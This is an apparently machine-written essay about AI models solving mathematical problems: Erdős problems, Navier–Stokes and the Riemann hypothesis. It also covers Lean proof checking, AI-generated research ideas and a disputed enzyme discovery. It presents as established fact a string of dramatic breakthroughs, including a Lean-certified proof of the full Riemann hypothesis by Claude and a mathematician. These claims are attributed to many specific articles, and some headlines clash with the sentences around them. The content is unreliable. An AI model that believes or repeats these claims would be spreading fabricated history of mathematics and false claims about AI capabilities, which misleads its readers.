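Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks each step against basic logical axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

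Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended or that the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution.

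### The Erdős problems

Seven months later an OpenAI model did solve a well-known Erdős problem, the problem of how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove the conjecture, was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

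Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of how often models fail, which a single success doesn't show. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were unsolved in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

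Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Counting these, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

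Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, but the successful ones cost at most about $5,400 in total. More than 97% of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. Still, no mathematician had to read a failed proof.

The score of two may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can be a large project. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Much of the Lean code was a proof, from scratch, of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

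Some of the problems were also solved quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October. This count includes any solutions by people, but many of the 17 came from OpenAI's October release of proofs. Bloom had earlier estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of similar quality.

### OpenAI's announcements

OpenAI began publishing results in batches in August 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten proofs by an early version of Astra, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from recent papers without citing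 them properly. People had therefore already done more of the work on these two proofs than readers of the announcement would have thought, though this doesn't make the proofs wrong.

In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow can break down by producing infinite values. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

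It is less clear how independently the model worked. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars running its model on the Millennium problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was working on Navier–Stokes with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Even if OpenAI is right, a company that knows a rival has succeeded has valuable evidence that the problem is worth the money.

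In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a result that Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes as stronger than OpenAI's. They claim that the equations can break down even when no outside force pushes the fluid. Later that month, Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* said it was not yet clear whether OpenAI's solution would stand up to scrutiny.

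On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong.

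OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. An OpenAI representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* said the company had published about half the results without full verification. Many of the rest had Lean proofs. Readability was another problem. One mathematician looked up a paper on a question he had long found interesting and said he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026).

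### The Riemann hypothesis

The most important result of the October release concerned prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the points at which the zeta function equals zero. He proposed that all of these zeros, except some that are easy to locate, have a real part (the first of a point's two coordinates) of exactly ½, so that they lie on one line.

The position of the zeros limits how irregularly the primes can occur. If no zero has a real part above θ (theta), the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most about x^θ, ignoring factors that grow slowly. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The error in the estimate is at most about 10¹², a tiny fraction of the total, if θ is ½, as Riemann proposed, but it could be as large as 10²¹, or about 5% of the total, if θ is 7/8.

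Mathematicians call the weaker statement, that some fixed θ below 1 works, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Before October nobody had proved it for any such θ. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that one of OpenAI's manuscripts claims a proof for 7/8 and another for 11/12. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

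Only six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the full hypothesis, along with a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

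Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separately written kernel found no errors. If the full hypothesis is true, both of OpenAI's boundaries are also correct, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's arguments for them were valid.

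Understanding the proof has taken longer than checking it. Newspapers widely reported that a written version filled 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said he had made it absurdly long as a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, which Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says also passed independent checks. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, still relied on thirteen unproved steps. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account of the central argument for human readers, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it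 awards the prize.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt, whereas Alpöge used his expertise in repeated attempts with Claude to get closer to the proof. The zeta result was one of OpenAI's exceptions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the result did not follow the company's fixed procedure and that people edited the write-up.

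In the note announcing his proof, Alpöge says he had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He found a way to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and led Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him after that.

One of his examples starts from a method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a simpler version of the hypothesis. Stepanov proved an upper limit on the number of points of a certain kind by building a function that equals zero at all of them. A function can have at most as many zeros as its degree D, a measure of its complexity, and a zero of multiplicity m counts m times. If every point is a zero of multiplicity m, there are at most D/m points. With a degree of 1,000 and a multiplicity of 10, for example, there are at most 100.

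Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a weighted count of primes up to X, it suggested a chain of length √X, so a count up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge expected the idea to astonish other mathematicians. He also admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude used, so he could not have supplied all of it himself.

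His account is the main evidence about who did what, and he works for the company that sells Claude. But by that account he also played an essential part. He chose the problem, saw which simpler case mattered and recognised when an approach was promising, so the account isn't evidence that Claude could have proved the hypothesis after a single request.

OpenAI's model contributed too. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a version of Stepanov's method, which the blogger thezvi traces to OpenAI's release that day in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof was finished by 16 November, so an idea from one company's model had become part of another's proof in less than six weeks, with a person connecting the two. Cumulative culture works the same way, but usually much more slowly.

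### The originality of the methods

Mathematicians find the originality of the quasi-Riemann proof mainly in how it joins existing ideas. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had developed some of the techniques with Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that people had toyed with many of these ideas but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. This is combinational creativity of a very high order. The proof plainly meets Boden's requirement of an intelligible and valuable link, and experts who knew the existing ideas had not found that link.

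An earlier result supports the same point. In August, Alpöge and another mathematician, Furman, used Claude to prove that slightly more than two thirds of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from a previous best of slightly more than 5/12. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) then proved a bound of this size by combining older papers, and asks whether someone could have done so 26 years earlier. Such a proof is easier to find once somebody has shown that the result is true. But if the older papers went uncombined for so long, there may be many more results that a machine could find by reading widely and trying combinations.

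The full proof is harder to classify. Keating's first impression was that it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof, and he called it a very big leap forward. His Oxford colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of it was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but did not yet know what it was. The proof had therefore not yet given any human reader an explanation in Deutsch's sense.

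Some evidence already shows that its ideas are useful elsewhere. In a footnote to his announcement, Alpöge suggests a new argument for a famous theorem by Pierre Deligne. Zhang (2026), in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II*, worked it out more clearly and says that the theorem previously had three proofs. However, Alpöge's note suggests that this argument was largely his own.

In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. The first would be transformational creativity and the second combinational. What is known so far fits combinational creativity better. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' Move 37. The comparison fits here too, because AlphaGo surprised the experts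 without changing the rules of Go.

Only 35 days before Alpöge's announcement, Tao had also predicted that an AI-assisted proof would come in perhaps 2050. Experts evidently find it hard to predict which problems need ideas that a machine can't produce. Although a mathematician helped to guide the work, the proof counts strongly against Cropley's claim that language models can never produce anything both original and excellent.

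### Choosing problems and concepts

In nearly all these cases, people chose the problem. Erdős posed the problems on Bloom's list, Bloom selected the 68 hardest, and OpenAI decided which 4,000 to give its model. These choices also required creativity. A computer could produce any number of true theorems, for example by adding pairs of large numbers, but almost none would be worth reading.

Mathematicians call the invention of new concepts and frameworks theory building, and it was still unclear in November whether AI could do it. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two. Verifiers such as Lean are little help with theory building. They can check a theorem about negative numbers once somebody has defined them, but they can't show that the definition will be useful for centuries.

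Tao has argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and replacing the first proof with the right one. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes this advice, which fits what Holtz and Rubinstein have done with the Riemann proof. AI systems can do some of this work too. Claude did much of the shortening of the Lean code, and AI systems helped Rubinstein write his guide.

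Most mathematicians do not yet work this way. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research, though authors may not mention every use.

### Research ideas in machine learning

Research ideas are a more direct test of choosing what to study. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared ideas from a language model with ideas from 49 researchers who study language technology. Experts rated each idea's novelty from 1 to 10 without knowing its source. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the researchers' 4.84. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

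*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, tested whether the ideas worked. Forty-three researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers' scores then fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, including on novelty. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

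A proposal can seem original because it leaves out a difficulty that would have put off an expert, and reviewers may notice this only when they see the results. The study shows that rating an idea's novelty is a poor substitute for testing it. It used a model from 2024, so it doesn't show how a model from late 2026 would perform.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used much newer models. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

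Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the judges may have favoured answers like their own. Still, the agents struggled with a part of research that mathematical benchmarks don't measure. Their code worked, but an experiment can run on working code without answering the research question.

### The disputed enzyme system

Biologists can check predictions, but the process is slow. A chemist must make an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, before testing whether it works as predicted. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times*, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen disputed the credit. The group said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

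A laboratory test could confirm that the enzymes work without settling this dispute. If the group is right, Claude got much of the discovery from the people who were already making it. It may still have added something important, such as a connection they had missed, but outsiders would need the full record of the conversations to judge how much it contributed. The disagreement over Navier–Stokes is similar. Millions of people now discuss unfinished work with AI systems, so it will become harder to tell where an idea started.

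### Why a reliable verifier matters so much

Verifiers help both when developers train a model and when users later discard its failed attempts. Discarding matters most when success is rare. Suppose that a share f of a model's answers are correct, and that a judge accepts every correct answer but also a share e of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then:

f / (f + (1 − f) × e)

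If one in 50 of a model's answers is correct and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the others, only about 29% of the accepted answers are correct. A judge that never accepts a wrong answer raises this to 100%, even though the model is no better. If half the model's answers were correct, 95% of the answers accepted by the less reliable judge would be correct.

| Share of answers that are correct | Judge accepts 5% of wrong answers | Judge accepts no wrong answers |
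|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 100% |

Lean checks proofs almost perfectly, so a model that usually fails can still add reliably to mathematics. Human reviewers make more mistakes and get tired. If a model produced 1,000 research ideas and each took 100 hours to carry out, as in Si's experiment, testing them all would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. In fields where people have to test the ideas, a model therefore needs to pick good ones before testing begins.

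More computing power could narrow this difference in fields where a simulation or an automated laboratory can do the testing. Machine learning is one of the easier cases, because many of its experiments already run on computers. But the tests still have to measure the right thing. For example, a program that scores potential drugs only on how tightly they bind to a protein may select one that binds tightly but is toxic to patients.
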